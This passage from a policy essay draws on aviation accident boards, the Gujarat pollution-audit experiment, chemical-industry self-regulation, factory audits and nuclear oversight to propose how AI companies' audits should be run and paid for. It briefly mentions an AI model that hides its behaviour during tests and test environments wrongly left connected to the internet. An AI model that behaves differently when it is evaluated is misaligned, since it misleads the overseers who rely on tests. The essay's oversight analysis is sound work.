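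Operators must notify the Board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The Board then invites organisations that can help, typically the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, to become "parties" to the investigation. The FAA has a right to take part. The parties' technical experts join groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls, and one of the Board's investigators leads each group. The Board bars lawyers and insurers from these groups.

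Boeing's engineers may therefore help to examine a broken Boeing part, which is useful because they know it best. They can correct factual errors and submit their own proposed findings, which the Board publishes. They don't take part in the analysis or write the conclusions. The Board's staff draft the report, and its five members vote on the cause, usually in public.

The manufacturer still has an interest in the investigation's findings because the victims' families may sue it. It could steer investigators away from a weakness that only its own experts understand. Rival parties provide some protection, since a pilots' union has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. The law also bars the Board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so candor is slightly less risky for the company.

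The Board can punish a party that breaks its rules. During the door-panel investigation, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details and its own view of the cause. The Board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. In June 2025 the Board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

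Even so, the investigators never established which workers had left out the bolts. Boeing had no record of the panel's removal, and the factory's security video had been overwritten. A right to demand records is little use if nobody kept them, so AI companies would need a duty to log their agents' actions and changes to safeguards before anything goes wrong.

The Board's method would also fix a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI set the dates and could redact the findings. OpenAI's engineers could still explain the logs and correct mistakes, but an independent body would choose the questions and publish the conclusions. It might have to keep some technical details secret because someone could use a published account of an AI attack to repeat it, a problem the Board rarely has.

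### Crashes are hard to hide

Two crashes led investigators to discover how Boeing had described MCAS. The House committee then obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Without the sensor failures, the 2013 meeting notes would probably have stayed inside the company.

AI companies' mistakes are seldom as visible as plane crashes. A wrongful ban looks like any other to everyone but the user, and misuse that a company misses may never be traced to a model. A model that hides its behaviour during tests may not harm anyone until much later. Accident rates in aviation can also be calculated from a known number of flights, whereas AI companies publish neither the number of conversations in which serious misuse could have occurred nor the number in which it did.

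An investigation board for AI would therefore suit visible failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It would have almost no mistaken bans or missed misuse to investigate unless someone first looked for them by rereading randomly chosen cases and sending test requests.

Confidential reporting may transfer better to AI, because it is meant to reveal mistakes before they cause visible harm. Employees, contractors and outside testers could report to a body that neither regulates nor competes with their companies. If a tester reported that a supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet, the body could warn every other company using the same supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI both had trouble with test environments from Irregular in 2026, so a report from the first company to notice could have reduced the risk to others.

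NASA's way of protecting reporters' identities would be harder to copy at AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes on similar routes, but perhaps only five people worked on a particular test of an AI model. Removing their names wouldn't hide them from their manager. The body might have to hold back some reports until it could combine them with others, and the law would have to protect reporters whose employers guessed who they were.

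## Experiments and statistical studies of auditing

The histories of finance and aviation can't show what would have happened under other rules. Deloitte might or might not have criticised Arthur Andersen if someone else had assigned the review. To find out whether a rule matters, researchers have to compare similar firms under different rules, ideally with the rules assigned at random. An experiment in India did this for auditors who measure factory pollution. Studies of American chemical plants and of factories that supply Western brands provide weaker evidence, because the companies chose the arrangements themselves.

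### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant ordinarily chooses the auditor and pays it directly. The rules look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no plant may keep the same firm for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certification.

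Nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about $800. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator hardly used the reports, and industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator ignored them.

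Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the ordinary rules and put the other 233, picked at random, under a new scheme:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
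2. A central fund paid the auditor, so the plant paid nothing.
3. The fee was a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
4. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plant. They typically came about ten days after the auditor.

In the second year, the fund also based auditors' pay on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

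Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that were under the ordinary rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Ordinary rules | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
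| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but re-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

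Some audit firms (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) worked for plants in both groups at once, and they reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new scheme than at the others. So better auditors signing up for the new scheme can't explain the result.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

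One common measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants that didn't send their waste water elsewhere for treatment, more than six times the limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring that average down to about 148, still nearly five times the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

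The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. A few plants under the ordinary rules had extreme readings, which also added a good deal to the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded because they had the most to fear. When a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. If this explanation is right, an honest audit changes a company's behaviour mainly when a bad report is likely to lead to a serious penalty.

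### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new scheme had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, a fixed and higher fee, and re-checks. The experiment tested these changes only together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began in the second year. Pollution reported by auditors in the new scheme then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. The bonus probably caused this, but something else could have changed between the two years. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improve accuracy by themselves, since auditors at ordinary plants became more accurate after colleges re-checked one of their clients.

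The researchers argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the plant. If re-checks were the only change, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody tested it, and a government that copied only the central fund couldn't expect the same 80% fall.

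The full scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, and the fall in pollution may have been worth about $7,300 per plant. Those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The effect could fade after two years if, for example, auditors and the colleges that check them began to collude.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers can rarely assign companies at random to an industry's own safety programme, so they compare members with non-members. The most closely studied programme is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one firm's failure often harms its whole industry,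 which gives firms a reason to regulate each other but also tempts each one to leave the effort to the rest.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste and releases, for example, but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

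King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that joined the industry's self-regulation program were dirtier than average for their sector. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. The safest reading is that the study found no sign that membership helped.

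The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members, but not members, began cutting faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to firms outside the programme. If so, it could have reduced pollution in ways that a comparison of members with non-members would not show.

Self-selection is another difficulty. If firms join because they expect trouble cutting their pollution, membership will look harmful even if it helps. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on reasons for joining that don't directly affect a plant's own pollution. Suppose political pressure over a chemical company's New Jersey plant leads the company to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too. The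 pressure shouldn't otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits, so they could use pressure on a firm's other plants to estimate how membership affects a given plant's pollution.

They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. But the estimate depends on the method. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found no average effect in most of their analyses and an increase of 7–9% in several. They also assume that firms don't share cleaner technology between their plants, which may not be entirely true. There is fairly good evidence that the programme failed to cut its members' pollution, and weaker evidence that it made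 pollution worse.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. According to their slides on the research, they looked at accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

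The same programme may have done better on accidents than on routine pollution because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is correct, AI companies will follow their rules on theft of their models more reliably than their rules on harm to strangers or wrongful bans.

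### Adding outside certifiers

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification, which let researchers study whether an outside check would fix a weak programme.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members and non-members before and after the change to third-party certification. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out an effect, particularly on accidents, which are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

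King had higher hopes for the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies give little support to that judgment, at least on certification.

Certification may have failed because chemical companies chose their own certifiers, as firms did in Gujarat's ordinary audits. They probably did choose them, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited firm didn't hire its own auditor. The codes may also have been at fault, because a certifier who checks that a company has a plan to reduce pollution can pass it even if its pollution stays the same. The audits in Illinois will have both features, because AI developers will hire the auditor and write the framework it applies.

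### Which firms keep their promises

An average can hide the firms that take self-regulation seriously. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a programme in which businesses promise to look for their own violations. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes a study of it by the business scholar Michael Toffel and the law professor Jodi Short. Facilities that made the promise had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the researchers found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities that already had clean records.

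Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement backed by the threat of penalties.

Regulators could use this by giving companies more freedom only after they have built up a good record. This is harder with AI companies, because most have published safety rules for only a few years and nobody has independently checked how well they followed most of those rules. A regulator would first have to create the record, for example by reviewing a random sample of each company's bans. Without one, the regulator could easily assume that a company keeps its promises because they are well written.

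### Who pays the factory auditor

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions. Western brands rely on such auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. Either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit.

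*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry. When the factory or its sales agent paid for the audit, the auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

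That effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, though the two numbers measure different things. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid for its audit usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor the way plants in Gujarat could. The difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay the auditor.

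The factory study was also not an experiment. Interviews with auditing staff gave no sign that brands singled out the worst or best factories to pay for their audits, but the factories that paid may have differed from the others in some way the researchers missed. No one re-checked the factories, so a longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate.

The number of violations reported also varied with who did the audit. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams reported about 5% more violations and mixed teams about 7% more. Teams also reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

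### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and which inspects their plants. In a detailed 1994 study of the institute, Joseph Rees claimed that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

King and Lenox summarise his explanations. The industry had few companies, so each could watch the others. Government regulation limited competition between them, which left an operator less to gain by cutting corners. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish an operator who ignored the institute. Twice, the institute showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected each plant itself and ordered one of them to shut down.

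These explanations fit the failure of Responsible Care, which had far more members and no such regulator behind it. But they come from comparing two industries that differ in many other ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually joins a programme at the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Nuclear plants may have become safer mainly because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators had just seen how much an accident could cost them.

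AI meets only the first of Rees's three conditions. A few companies build the most advanced models, but they compete fiercely, and no federal body has the legal power to shut down a model because a private reviewer found its safety work inadequate. The government can still find ways to act, as its export control order against Anthropic showed. If Rees is right, a joint institute run by AI companies would need a regulator it could refer its worst cases to.

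### Choosing and paying AI auditors

None of these studies examined an AI company, so applying them to AI involves inference. For each way of paying or choosing an auditor, the table lists the closest measurement and, separately, the assumptions needed to apply it to AI companies.

| Arrangement | What researchers measured | What would have to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Auditors in Gujarat falsely passed 29% of readings | AI auditors depend on repeat business in the same way |
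| A pooled fund pays | False passes fell to 5%, but the scheme also assigned auditors, raised fees and re-checked readings | The companies that pay into the fund don't control it |
| An insurer pays | Factory auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid (6.5 against 5.9) | An insurer, like a buyer, suffers when the auditor misses a problem |
| The government assigns the auditor | The same fall to 5%, with researchers making the assignments at random | Officials assign auditors just as impartially |

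Under both the White House accord and the Illinois law, the company hires its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry about this, but its 29% figure isn't a forecast for AI audits. Auditors with a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors can encourage better work, but they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without oversight (the rating agencies were such a market). Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the problem, because the company still decides whom to invite.

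A pooled fund would be affordable. If six companies each needed a $1 million audit, and re-checking a fifth of the work added 20% to the cost, the total would be $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. Who controls the fund matters more than its size. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money and chose the auditors at random, so they didn't test a fund run by the polluters. A fund board made up of AI executives could favor lenient auditors, just as a single company might.

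An insurer would want the truth only about losses it covers. If its policy pays at most $100 million, it has little reason to spend extra to find out whether a model could cause $10 billion in damage. No study in this section tested audits that an insurer paid for.

Random assignment by a government would leave officials little room for favouritism, but it needs a list of qualified auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can examine an advanced AI model. Learning how an AI company works also takes longer than measuring a factory's chimney emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. The factory study supports shorter assignments, because auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer violations. One compromise is to assign an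 organisation for three years but change some of its staff each year.

Re-checks would need the most adjustment. If a regulator had a 20% chance of re-checking each of six audits a year, it would re-check none of them in 26% of years (0.8⁶). It should instead re-check part of every audit, such as a fifth of the tests or case files. This would work well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a ban file contains a notice or how long an appeal took, but much less well for a conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because no second team can measure the true risk.

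Even accurate audits may not change behavior much without penalties. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that reduced their pollution. The White House accord includes no such penalty, and the fines in Illinois are small. Publicity and lawsuits might add some pressure, but the experiment didn't test them.

Six companies are too few for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a single AI company issues enough bans for one. A regulator could give reviewers 2,000 randomly chosen ban files. The company would choose and pay the reviewers for half the files, and a central fund would pay reviewers assigned by lot for the other half. Ideally, many of the same people would work under both arrangements, as some auditors did in Gujarat. If reviewers found errors in 3% of the company's half and 6% of the other, the gap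 of 3 percentage points would be larger than its margin of error of about 1.8 points. Specialists could then reread a sample from both halves, without knowing which was which, to find out whether reviewers were more accurate or only harsher when the fund paid them.
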